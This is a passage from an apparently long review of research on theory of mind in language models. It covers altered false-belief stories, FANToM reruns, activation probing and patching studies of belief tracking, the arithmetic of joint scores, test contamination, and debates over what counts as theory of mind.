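On the five altered stories in the table, the version of Claude with reasoning got everything right, while the version without it lost half a mark on six of the ten questions. In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes the label himself and then reads the label, "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. They asked this follow-up only when a model had not provided usable reasoning, so the two versions of Claude did not take quite the same test.

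On the Imposing Memory test of nested beliefs, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without. In one reasoning summary, it set out what each character believed before answering, much as the SimToM prompt instructs models to do. It did this without being told to, so reasoning models may need less help from prompts. But the question was about what one character thought another believed, so Claude did not have to notice that beliefs mattered.

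Reasoning alone doesn't guarantee a good score. De Haan and colleagues could not afford to run the larger tests, so they used the thought-tracing study's scores, which cover slightly older models. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 44.4% of the FANToM sets, compared with 11.1% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, solved at most 1.9% at any effort setting.

### Two stories that defeated every model

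No model fully solved either story in the last row of the table. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and goes to school. Lin moves it to an aquarium and leaves. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Both stories end by saying that Adu enters the room and doesn't know what happened while he was away. The model has to complete two sentences, one about where Adu will look for the flower and one about where he thinks it is.

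The intended answers are the aquarium and the suitcase, because Adu can see the flower. GPT-5 earned half marks on both questions about the aquarium. It scored zero on the suitcase story, and the other models scored zero on both stories.

De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they cannot picture the scene. This is possible, but the models did well on another story in which Jake finds a see-through shoe box full of toys. That story includes the words "you can see what is inside", whereas in the flower stories the reader must infer what Adu sees. The models may have trouble with this inference and not with transparency itself. In 2024, a similar hint did not help GPT-4 with transparent containers, so newer models may have improved here.

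The intended answers are also less clear than they should be. Neither story says Adu looks around the room. As he opens the door, he would still expect the flower to be where he left it, and a moment later he would see that it wasn't there. Asking where he "will look" suggests the earlier moment. The statement that he doesn't know what happened is accurate, because he didn't see Lin move the flower, but it also encourages the reader to think he is mistaken. A better version would say that Adu has looked around and ask where he now thinks the flower is.

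No people took these versions, and people had failed half of the similar stories Strachan's team gave them. The models' scores of zero are therefore weak evidence that they lack theory of mind.

In another of the new stories, Jake, who cannot read, comes to a sign that says Leiden is to the left and Amsterdam to the right. The model has to say which way he will turn. GPT-5 scored zero and Claude got full marks with reasoning, but nothing in the story determines which way Jake goes.

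The team also wrote a version that asks about Lin, who moved the flower, but did not report results for it. That question would have been more informative because a model can answer it without inferring what anyone can see.

### Recognising the test

When Claude got the suitcase story wrong, its reasoning summary called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues sometimes found similar remarks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that false-belief tests and their correct answers are widely available online, and so are probably in most models' training data.

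De Haan and colleagues doubt that recognising the tests explains their results, because the models had also improved on other kinds of test. That argument is only partly convincing, since the Strange Stories date from 1994 and are well known too. The altered stories are better evidence. In one of them, Lin phones Adu to say he is going to move the flower. A model that always gave the standard answer would have failed this story, but every reasoning model got full marks on it.

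Claude may still have done worse on the suitcase story because it mistook the altered version for the familiar one. Claude's remark fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since written reasoning can be misleading.

Games are harder than stories to solve by remembering answers. Sohail and colleagues replaced the names of the moves in rock-paper-scissors with the letters J, Q and Z, because language models have biases in the ordinary version. GPT-5 still scored higher than people. Even if it recognised the game from its rules, it could not have known its opponent's moves in advance. Rocca and colleagues designed their word game partly to avoid stories that models might have seen in training, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on most of it.

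### FANToM in 2026

Lukas Frei reran part of FANToM on newer models and published the results on the forum LessWrong in 2026. To save time and money, he used 174 of the 870 question sets, chosen to keep the original mix of conversation lengths and question types. GPT-5.5 got 67.4% on the joint All score, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all got above 60%. The human score from 2023 was 87.5%.

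Frei compares these results with the 12.3% that GPT-4 scored in 2023 without a chain of thought. With one, GPT-4 scored 26.6%, which is a fairer starting point if the newer models reasoned before answering. Frei's sample also includes control conversations, on which earlier models had scored higher. The 2023 study marked answers with fixed rules, while Frei used a language model, GPT-5.4-nano, which may accept a correct list of names that a simple program would reject. These differences probably don't explain all of the improvement since 2023, because it is so large, but they make its exact size uncertain.

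Frei describes two main kinds of failure. In the first, the model fails to account for someone's absence. In one example, Josue talks about volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador before Nathaniel joins the conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 still assumed that Nathaniel knew about it, because Josue had told the group.

In the second, the model requires explicit proof that someone knows something. Tatianna joins Cheyenne, Jada and Cash and tells them how she has used her difficulties to help others. Jada replies that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. Frei argues that Cash heard this exchange and so must have learned from it, but GPT-5.5 required a clearer sign. He found that models asked to list everyone who knew something often left people out. In 2023, models had more often included people who had been absent. GPT-4 had been similarly cautious about faux pas stories.

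Some apparent errors may reflect flaws in the test. For example, Collin mistakes Nina for Elena and so presumably assumes that she knows what Elena heard. A commenter argued that in such cases the model's answer may rest on a different but reasonable interpretation of who is who. Frei agreed and suggested that future tests also examine the reasoning behind an answer.

### How far behind people are they?

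The human score comes from students who attempted only 32 sets, so chance could have affected it considerably. Neither Frei nor Kim and colleagues calculated a margin of error for the gap between people and GPT-5.5, so the following calculation is not theirs.

It starts with a 95% confidence interval for each score, calculated with Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. Such an interval is a range that would contain the true score in about 95% of repeated samples. GPT-5.5's score corresponds to about 117 of the 174 sets. (No whole number of sets gives exactly 67.4%, so Frei may have left a few out.)

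| | Sets solved | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | 28 of 32 | 87.5% | 71.9% to 95.0% |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | about 117 of 174 | 67.2% | 60.0% to 73.8% |

The gap between the two scores is 20.3 points. Newcombe's method gives an interval for this gap by combining the distances from each score to the ends of its own interval:

lower limit = 20.3 − √(15.6² + 6.5²) ≈ 3 points

upper limit = 20.3 + √(7.5² + 7.3²) ≈ 31 points

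The lower limit uses the 15.6-point distance from the human score down to the low end of its interval, 71.9%, and the 6.5-point distance from GPT-5.5's score up to the high end of its interval, 73.8%. The upper limit uses the opposite end of each interval.

Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 32 human sets, so testing more people would narrow the range more than testing more models. The real uncertainty is greater, because the calculation treats every set as independent even though several can come from the same conversation and each student answered more than one.

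The people also had fewer chances to make a mistake. Kim and colleagues asked them the two-option belief question and the two list questions, but not the yes-or-no questions, which they considered redundant for people but which the models also had to get right. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Frei found that models were also clearly behind people when he separately scored the questions about who could answer a question or had access to information.

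GPT-5.5 probably still does worse than these students on FANToM, but a new human study with the same questions and marking could find that the difference is small.

### Beliefs that change

Sally-Anne stories and FANToM conversations usually test whether a model can say what someone believes at the end. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tests whether models can also say what someone believed earlier. In one of its conversations, Alex wants to book a restaurant for an anniversary dinner and assumes he can do so on the day. Ben, the manager, tells him the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The model then has to say what Alex believed before this, what he believes now and when he changed his mind.

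A Llama model wrote the conversations by playing both characters, Alex and Ben. Before each remark, it wrote a private thought for the speaker, such as "I believe that ...", which the other character could not see. The researchers planned the changes of belief in advance, so they knew when each should happen. Further checks by language models removed conversations in which the planned changes did not occur, along with questions that were unclear or had the wrong answer.

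This left 5,794 questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. These are the scores on three kinds of question:

| Model | Belief before the change | Belief after the change | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9% | 71.3% | 76.1% |
| Mistral Large | 40.0% | 65.7% | 75.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 30.0% | 64.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.6% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
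| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.1% | 57.9% | 47.2% |
| Average | 27.7% | 63.9% | 67.5% |

The models averaged 44.7% on false beliefs and did worse on earlier beliefs. The two smallest models scored well below chance on earlier beliefs, so they must have picked particular wrong answers more often than random guessing would. In the restaurant example, one of the wrong options is the belief Alex holds after the change, and a model that always picked it would score zero.

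Nguyen and colleagues suggest that recent information crowds out earlier beliefs, as it can in human memory. But a language model can access the whole conversation when it answers, so it doesn't have to remember the way a person does. The team did not test the explanation directly, for example by varying how long ago the change happened.

They also argue that the problem isn't one of scale, because it persists in larger models. The results in the table are more encouraging. Llama 3.3 70B did far better on earlier beliefs than the two smaller Llama models, though still much worse than it did on current beliefs. None of the six models tested is a recent frontier model. The study also has no human scores, and people might find these questions hard too, particularly if the character never said aloud what he used to believe.

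Another test, DynToM, has questions about how a character's mental states change over several scenes. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.7% on it, Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7%, and OpenAI's downloadable GPT-oss-20B scored 13.0%, about the score expected from guessing among seven or eight options. Llama's score rose to 32.6% when it was shown solved questions about the same character, but GPT-oss barely improved. These models are also small, so it remains unclear whether frontier models have the same weakness. *MuSeToM* (2026) adds questions about whether someone *should* change her mind after receiving new evidence.

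### Scores for newer models

In October 2026, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, published scores for two models from the middle of the year, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and a July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. They were mainly interested in Jev, a program that chooses among given options and attaches a probability to each, instead of writing text. They compared it with 11 other models on 11,117 questions from nine existing tests. These are some of the results, with the last column giving each test equal weight:

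| Model | FANToM | SimpleToM | Hi-ToM (nested beliefs) | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79.6% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 version | 77.6% | 55.2% | 55.8% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 49.7% | 64.9% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.8% | 67.0% | 41.6% | 65.4% |

Theory of mind in OpenAI's models has probably improved since 2023, although this result suggests otherwise, because newer models have done much better on the full FANToM sets and on altered stories. The models had to reply with the label of an option, which may have prevented Luna from benefiting from a chain of thought. The FANToM and SimpleToM questions also had only two options, and Chung and colleagues scored each question separately, which can hide contradictory answers about the same person.

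The ranking also changed with the format. In another experiment, the models chose an answer together with a reason for it, from a list that mixed right and wrong ones. Luna got both right 77.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 70.9%. The FANToM figures in the table can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 67.4% either, so they don't show whether the models of mid-2026 are closer to people.

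## Do models represent beliefs, or follow patterns of wording?

A test score alone often can't show whether a model worked out what Sally believes or completed a familiar pattern of words. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, if the model is one that anyone can download. They have found signs that some models keep track of what each character knows, at least in very simple stories.

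### Reading activations and changing them

As a language model processes a text, each layer of its network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A probe is a small program that learns to read information from these activations, such as whether a character believes a certain statement. If a probe works on new stories, the activations contain that information.

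But the model may not use this information. The noise of a car's engine reveals roughly how fast the car is going, but muffling the engine doesn't slow the car down. To find out whether a model uses information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two stories and copy some of the activations from one run into the other.

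Probing can only identify correlations, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, while patching can reveal causes. But *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier advice to treat a patching result as evidence that an activation contributes to the answer under a particular set-up, not as a full explanation of how the model works.

### Reading and steering beliefs

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used both methods on BigToM stories. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The model read the story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." Some probes predicted whether Noor would believe the statement, and others predicted whether an observer who knows everything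 would believe it.

The team trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words. In Mistral-7B, a small model, the best probe for the observer's view was right 97.8% of the time. Probes on most heads could not detect the character's view, but the best one was right 78.3% of the time.

Noor's belief depends on both what is in the pitcher and whether she saw the swap. The probes were too simple to combine separate records of these facts, so Mistral must have combined them itself. But it may not have used the result.

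Zhu and colleagues therefore pushed the activations of the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered questions about what characters believed. These are the percentages of correct answers, with "both" meaning that the model got both versions of a story right:

| Direction of the push | Mistral: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek-7B: true belief | False belief | Both |
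|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| True for the character | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| False for the observer | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| True for the character and false for the observer | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The last direction nearly doubled the share of stories that Mistral got right in both versions. It also raised Mistral's score on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71%, although the team had found the direction using BigToM. Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, hardly changed. These results are good evidence that the activations affect how Mistral answers questions about beliefs.

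DeepSeek's results are much weaker. It improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones, and its score for both was lower than with a random push. The push may mostly have made the model more likely to treat characters as mistaken.

Some of Mistral's improvement also came from choosing the right letter. In one story, Juan doesn't notice that a cat has crushed his tomatoes. Before the push, Mistral chose the letter for "crushed" but wrote that Juan believed the tomatoes were ripe. In at least three of the 33 false-belief answers that the push corrected, Mistral had already written the right belief but chosen the wrong letter.

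### How a model looks up what Bob believes

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the whole process by which models track beliefs. They asked whether models use a systematic method or rely on superficial associations. Natalie Shapira had previously led the "Clever Hans" study, which argued that models rely on shortcuts.

In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person couldn't have seen it being filled. The team mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct. When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, they concluded that the model works as follows:

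1. **Numbering.** The model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. **Binding.** It copies the markers for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", where they serve as an address. It does the same with Carla, the cup and "coffee".
3. **Finding the drink's number.** The question brings the markers for Carla and the cup to the end of the prompt. The model matches them with the address at "coffee" and retrieves the marker "second drink".
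4. **Finding the word.** It uses that marker to retrieve "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call this kind of retrieval a lookback. They tested each step by swapping activations between pairs of stories, using 80 pairs per experiment.

In the last step, they paired this story with one about different drinks, where the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activations at the end of the prompt from the tea story into the original. The model answered "tea" when the activations came from a layer after 56, but "beer" when they came from layers 34 to 52. Neither question had "beer" as its answer, so the copied activations can't have contained the name of a drink. They must have contained something like "first drink", which the model then used to look up the drink in the original story.

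To test the binding, the team reversed the order of the two sentences in the second story, which gave each drink the opposite markers. They then copied the activations for each drink onto the same word in the original story. The question about Carla's cup still pointed to the second person and container, but "beer" now carried those markers, and the model answered "beer". This worked in layers 33 to 38.

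They tested the numbering by swapping the activations for the people and containers in layers 20 to 34 while holding the drinks' activations fixed. The answer again changed to the other drink. When they let the drinks' activations update too, the answer stayed the same, because the addresses and the question had changed together. A superficial association between words would not predict these results.

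### Adding who can see whom

In other versions, the story states who can see whom, for example "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Bob should then know that the cup contains coffee. The team proposes that the model creates a marker for this sentence and uses it in another lookback to retrieve information about Carla.

They paired stories in which Bob couldn't see Carla with stories in which he could, and copied activations from the second kind to the first:

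| Activations copied | Layers where "unknown" changed to the drink |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and the end of the prompt | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap worked alone, but making both at once did. This fits the idea that the model is matching a marker in the sentence with a copy of it in the question, since changing only one of them would break the match. The team thinks the model retrieves Carla's order marker, but describes this as speculation.

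The lookup in the first four steps could also answer questions that aren't about beliefs, such as what Carla put in the cup. Only the sentence about who can see whom requires the model to account for someone's point of view, and that sentence supplies what a reader of an ordinary story would have to infer. The prompt also specifies that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe.

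The method may also be fragile. The team tried 15 models and studied the only three that scored above 80% both with and without sentences about visibility. In stories with three characters, these models all did well when nobody could see anyone else, but none consistently solved the stories that stated who could see whom.

The main experiments tested whether models could distinguish knowledge from ignorance, not whether they could attribute false beliefs. The team repeated some of them on BigToM, where swapping the information about whether a character had noticed an event switched the model's answer between true and false belief. They consider this preliminary evidence that the model uses a similar method there. But the model stored the markers in significantly different parts of its activations, so it may not have a single general system for beliefs.

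### How specific are the parameters involved?

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, changed the models' parameters instead of their activations. They estimated how much each parameter affected answers to false-belief stories and their controls, and excluded those also important for ordinary text. They then replaced the remaining sensitive parameters with an average value. Changing about 0.001% of a model's parameters in this way lowered its score substantially, while changing random ones did not.

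The results might suggest that the team had found where theory of mind is stored, but the damage wasn't that specific. These are some of the scores on Kosinski's stories:

| Model | Story | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | False belief about contents | 66% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | Someone tells the character about the move | 73% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | False belief about contents | 87.5% | 96% |
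| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The character looks inside the container | 41% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | False belief about contents | 18.5% | 54.5% |

Some models got worse at true-belief controls and better at false-belief stories. Many also got worse at copying text, and most scored lower on MMLU. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to rotary position embedding, a common method of representing where each word is in a text. Jamba, a model that doesn't use it, improved slightly, from 61.8% to 63.4% on average.

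The parameters therefore seem to help models keep track of where things are in a text, which many tasks besides false-belief stories require. The reported damage is also somewhat exaggerated, because the team tried many different numbers of parameters for each model and reported the number that lowered its theory-of-mind score most.

### How much can patterns in language explain?

These studies looked inside a few models. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, instead compared the answers of 41 downloadable models from five families. They used 192 short unexpected transfer passages, half of them true-belief controls in which the character is present for the move. For each passage, they compared the probabilities of the object's first and second locations:

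log odds = log p(first location) − log p(second location)

Positive log odds mean that the model considers the first location more likely, which is right only if the character missed the move. Changing whether the character was present significantly shifted the log odds of 14 models, always in the right direction. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points on average for each tenfold increase in parameters.

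Wording also affected the answers. Most models were more likely to choose the first location when the passage ended "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended "John looks for the book in the". Trott and colleagues suggest that "John thinks" hints that John may be wrong. A model could learn this from text, since people often write "thinks" about beliefs that are uncertain or false.

The team found the same bias in the answers of 613 people, and it was about as large as the models' average. So a model's sensitivity to wording isn't by itself evidence that it lacks theory of mind. But the character's presence had a much larger effect on people's answers than on any model's.

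Trott and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities did not fully account for the human answers. Even after taking any one model's probabilities into account, knowing whether the character had been present still helped to predict people's answers. The best model explained 26% of the variation in people's answers from one passage to another. That figure probably understates how closely the model matches people, because each person read only one passage. This left about three people per passage, too few to measure people's preferences accurately.

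The team concludes that human reasoning about minds may well depend on more than exposure to language. Their results are consistent with this, but the team can't rule out that a larger model could learn the rest of this reasoning from text. They didn't test the leading commercial models, partly because developers don't disclose how they train those models.

### Can a real mechanism fail on altered stories?

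A model can have a systematic way of tracking who knows what and still fail when a story changes. For example, Prakash and colleagues found the lookbacks in Llama-3 70B, but a model of that name got most of ToMi's true-belief questions wrong when Jung's team tested it.

One possible reason is that the mechanism needs information that the altered stories don't state. Prakash's stories state that Bob can observe Carla, whereas readers of Ullman's transparent-bag story have to infer that Sam can see the popcorn. A model that doesn't make this inference lacks the information it needs to look up, even if it handles the later steps well. Pi's team had found that GPT-4 was weak at this inference.

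The model may instead infer that Sam can see the popcorn but still answer "chocolate" because the wording is familiar. This is plausible because Trott's results show that changing a verb can shift a model's answer. A swap experiment could help decide between the two explanations. Researchers could take a story the model gets wrong and copy in activations from a version that states that Sam sees the popcorn. If the answer became "popcorn", the missing inference would be the more likely cause. Prakash and colleagues didn't test this because they examined only stories the model had answered correctly.

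Researchers also need to separate questions that a model can answer with a shortcut from those it can't. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) does this in its study of nested beliefs in two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. It counts a question as solvable by a shortcut if, for example, the right answer matches the object's real location or a character's belief.

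## What can a test score show?

Researchers can look inside a model only if they can download it. For most of the leading models, they can see only the answers, so they need to know how much they can conclude from a test score. The difficulty is partly arithmetic and partly disagreement about what it means to have theory of mind.

### The arithmetic of joint scores

Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. Its chance of answering all k questions in a set correctly is:

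joint score = pᵏ

If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of five questions correctly, independently of the others, its chance of answering all five correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model answered all 16 of its prompts correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which corresponds to 98.2% accuracy on a single prompt, since 0.982¹⁶ is about 0.75. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, which corresponds to 90.4%.

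Half of those prompts only checked whether the model had followed the story. If both models got all of these right, their scores on the eight belief prompts would be 96.5% and 81.8%. Either way, the gap between the models is much smaller on single prompts than on whole tasks. The jump from 20% to 75% is therefore no evidence that a new ability suddenly appeared, and Kosinski calls the improvement gradual.

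In practice, mistakes are often related. A model that gets 90% of questions right in sets of five could have a joint score anywhere from 50% to 90%. It scores 90% if it gets every question wrong in one set out of ten and makes no other mistakes. It scores 50% if no set contains more than one mistake, because half the sets then contain one.

The faux pas test used by Shapira and colleagues has four questions per story. The third column raises each model's score on single questions to the fourth power:

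| Solver | Single questions | Joint score if mistakes were independent | Actual joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 30% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 28% | 25% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 68% | 21% | 18% |
| davinci-003 | 67% | 20% | 7% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 55% | 9% | 30% |

The last solver answered the fewest questions correctly but got the most stories completely right, because its mistakes fell in the same stories. It has no theory of mind, but it follows a simple rule with perfect consistency, and a joint score measures consistency as well as ability.

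One hard kind of question could also explain Davinci-003's 7%. If the model scored 95%, 95%, 70% and 8% on the four kinds of question, its average would be 67% and its joint score about 5%, even if its mistakes were independent. Shapira and colleagues recommend splitting a test by type of question and judging its difficulty by the lowest score.

Mistakes can also be spread more evenly across stories than chance would predict. Each of the ToMi stories that Shapira and colleagues rewrote had two first-order questions, and davinci-003 got 61.6% of these right, along with nearly all the factual questions. If the mistakes were independent, the joint score on all these questions would be about 37%, but it was 20.6%. This could happen if the model often named the same place for both characters, getting one right and the other wrong. With only 30 stories, chance may explain some of the difference.

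### What new questions rule out

A test is contaminated if its questions, or close variants of them, were in the model's training data. Writing new questions rules out memorised answers, but a model that has memorised the plot of Sally-Anne stories can still fill in the new names and objects.

A model may also have learned a more general pattern that happens to give the right answer. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* gives the example of Anne, who leaves her fork in the kitchen before Sally moves it to the bedroom. Asked where Anne will look, a model could answer "the kitchen" only because forks are usually there. Swapping the two rooms would expose this shortcut, which is why Kosinski included reversed versions of his stories.

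*Understanding Large Language Models* reports the objection that GPT-4 may have memorised the published tests Strachan's team gave it. But GPT-4 did about as well on the team's new items.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a second generation of tests whose questions were guaranteed not to be in the training data. That guarantee can only cover models trained before the questions were published, since later models may have been trained on them.

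Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman, who wrote the article with the fork example, are especially concerned about "training away", in which a developer updates a commercial model on the examples that critics used to show its weaknesses. They compare this to a machine that "multiplies" by looking up answers in a table and adds each problem it gets wrong to the table. It makes fewer mistakes over time but never learns to multiply. They don't present evidence that any developer has done this with a theory-of-mind test, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

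Hu, Sosa and Ullman say that new questions can't solve this problem, and recommend testing downloadable models, which don't change. Their claim about new questions is too strong. The multiplying machine would fail on problems outside its table, so a fresh set of questions would catch it at least once. Their recommendation is sensible for research on how models work, but it leaves out most of the models people use.

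Kosinski argues that some exposure to similar stories is unavoidable and is how a model would acquire theory of mind. Children also seem to learn about minds partly from stories about people who know different things. Shapira and colleagues reply that nobody can test the claim that the ability emerged by itself without seeing the training data, which might include data sets made to teach the skill or descriptions of the clinical tests.

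Kosinski is right that learning from similar examples isn't cheating, but it matters how widely a model can apply what it learned. A model that has learned from the Sally-Anne story that people don't know what they missed should also recognize that someone who leaves a group chat doesn't know what is said afterward. If it can't, it has probably learned something narrower about stories with baskets and boxes.

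### Does one failure settle the matter?

Shapira and colleagues hold that a model lacks theory of mind in general if it fails even one theory-of-mind task, because a general ability should work everywhere. They don't take success on one task as proof that a model has the ability.

Kosinski takes nearly the opposite view. He compares the tasks a model can't solve to white swans and those it can solve to black ones, and seeing many white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones. The two positions are compatible, because Shapira's team denies that models have a general ability, while Kosinski argues that failures can't show they have no ability at all. GPT-4 might have been able to infer beliefs in some stories but not in others.

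They also disagree about how well success on one task predicts success on others. Shapira and colleagues accept that a person who passes one theory-of-mind test is likely to have the ability more widely, but say that the same inference doesn't hold for models. Kosinski found that his 11 models' scores on the unexpected contents and unexpected transfer tasks had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. He thinks a single ability may be behind both. But his models ranged from tiny ones that solved nothing to GPT-4, and larger, newer models tend to be better at most things, so the two scores could rise together even if the tasks relied on different abilities.

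A failure may also have nothing to do with theory of mind. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Kosinski mentions children from poor families who failed a question on an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was. They might have reasoned well about a football match. Similarly, a model could fail the story of the transparent bag because it has trouble with transparency.

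Developmental psychologists have argued over this distinction for decades. When they made their tasks less demanding in other ways, they found signs of theory of mind in children who had failed the usual versions. Hu, Sosa and Ullman warn that the problem will get worse for language models. As models improve, researchers have to write more complicated stories to make them fail, and these stories increasingly test memory, attention to detail or knowledge of physics.

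A defender can excuse any failure by claiming that the model has the competence but an extra demand in the task hid it. That claim should at least predict that the model will succeed once the demand is removed. For transparent containers, this prediction partly held. Pi's team resolved many of GPT-4's errors by stating that the character looked at the container and recognised what was inside, though explaining transparency alone was not enough. But if removing one obstacle after another makes no difference, nobody has to accept that the model has a hidden competence.

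### Behaviour, computation or use

Suppose a model passed every story test without a mistake. Researchers would still disagree about what it had shown. Hu, Sosa and Ullman separate three claims, each of which includes the one before:

- The model gives the same answers as people.
- It reaches them by the same computation.
- That computation is a theory, in the sense of a model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which can be run backwards to work out the beliefs from the actions.

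They think much of the dispute arises because people who say that models have theory of mind usually mean the first claim, while critics usually dispute the second. To show that one claim can be true without the other, they use the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. An animal that touches its own forehead seems to recognise itself. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detected a red dot would also pass, but this wouldn't show that the robot recognised itself, or that the test was useless for animals.

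Hu, Sosa and Ullman want tests to examine the computation a model performs. Nobody can list every situation that calls for theory of mind, just as nobody can list every multiplication problem, so they suggest testing whether a model applies the same principle in new circumstances. In AGENT, a test they recommend, a system might learn from scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. It is then tested on scenes in which someone goes through a hole in a barrier instead of around it.

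This is a good way to test whether an ability is general, but it is less clear why the computation has to be the one people use. Psychologists haven't agreed on whether people use a theory, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or react directly to visible cues. A pocket calculator multiplies differently from a person with a pencil, and we still say that it can multiply. The robot's rule is inadequate because it works for only one trick, and a human method with the same limit would be inadequate too.

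Riemer and colleagues define theory of mind by what it achieves, so a model can have it without containing anything like a theory. They criticize most tests for measuring only predictions, which the models in their games often ignored when choosing a move. They also cite Bubeck's team, who admired GPT-4's theory of mind but noticed that its explanations could have little to do with how it reached its answers.

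Kosinski's standard is the least demanding. He leaves open whether GPT-4 really has theory of mind, but suggests that behaving as if it did may be enough for practical purposes. He borrows this from the mathematician Alan Turing, who observed that we never prove that other people think, but follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks."

This is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what a model will do. But 40 short stories are a small sample of behaviour. A model that answers correctly about Sam's bag of popcorn and then misjudges what a colleague knows is not behaving as if it had theory of mind, so showing that a model meets even Kosinski's standard requires much broader tests than his own.

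### Would people pass?

People don't meet every standard either. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot's paper in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) is about the curse of knowledge, the tendency for what we know to distort our judgement of what others believe.

In the story he used, Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister Beth moves the violin to a different container and then rearranges all four. The respondent has to give the chances, in percentages, that Alice will look first in each one. The story has three versions:

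- It doesn't say which container Beth chose.
- Beth chose the red one, which now stands where the blue one used to be.
- Beth chose the purple one, which stands somewhere else.

Alice knows the same things in all three, so the answer should not change. Yet when Susan Birch and Paul Bloom gave adults a task like this in 2007, those who knew where the violin was rated that container 11 percentage points higher. The container's position had a further effect of 15 points when it made the container a plausible place to look. Yongsatianchot used these figures for comparison and didn't test people himself. He also cites a 2014 study that re-estimated the effect, so the 11 points may not be exact.

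GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% in every version. GPT-4o gave it 43% when the story didn't say where the violin was and about 77% when it did, so the extra knowledge helped rather than misled it. GPT-4o-mini never averaged more than 35%, and tended to answer where the violin could be instead of where Alice would think it was.

GPT-5 therefore did better than people at ignoring what Alice didn't know. But Alice doesn't see the violin move in any version, so a model that always named the place where she had left it would get the same perfect score. Complete certainty isn't obviously the best answer either, because Alice might walk to the spot where the blue container used to stand. The adults, who gave blue a probability of between 59% and 71%, may have been allowing for this.

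Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how an average person would answer. GPT-5 predicted 80–85% for the blue container, which was too high. In about half of its answers, it referred to published research in its reasoning, usually from simpler experiments with two containers. Its perfect score is harder to interpret because it could evidently draw on the literature on such tests.

Whether GPT-5 did well depends on the standard. It gave the answer the test-maker wanted, but it didn't answer as people do or fully predict people's mistakes. Alon and colleagues point out that psychologists study biases to learn how the mind works, while engineers try to remove them. A tutor that assumes everyone reasons perfectly about other people could misjudge a teacher who overestimates what his pupils know.

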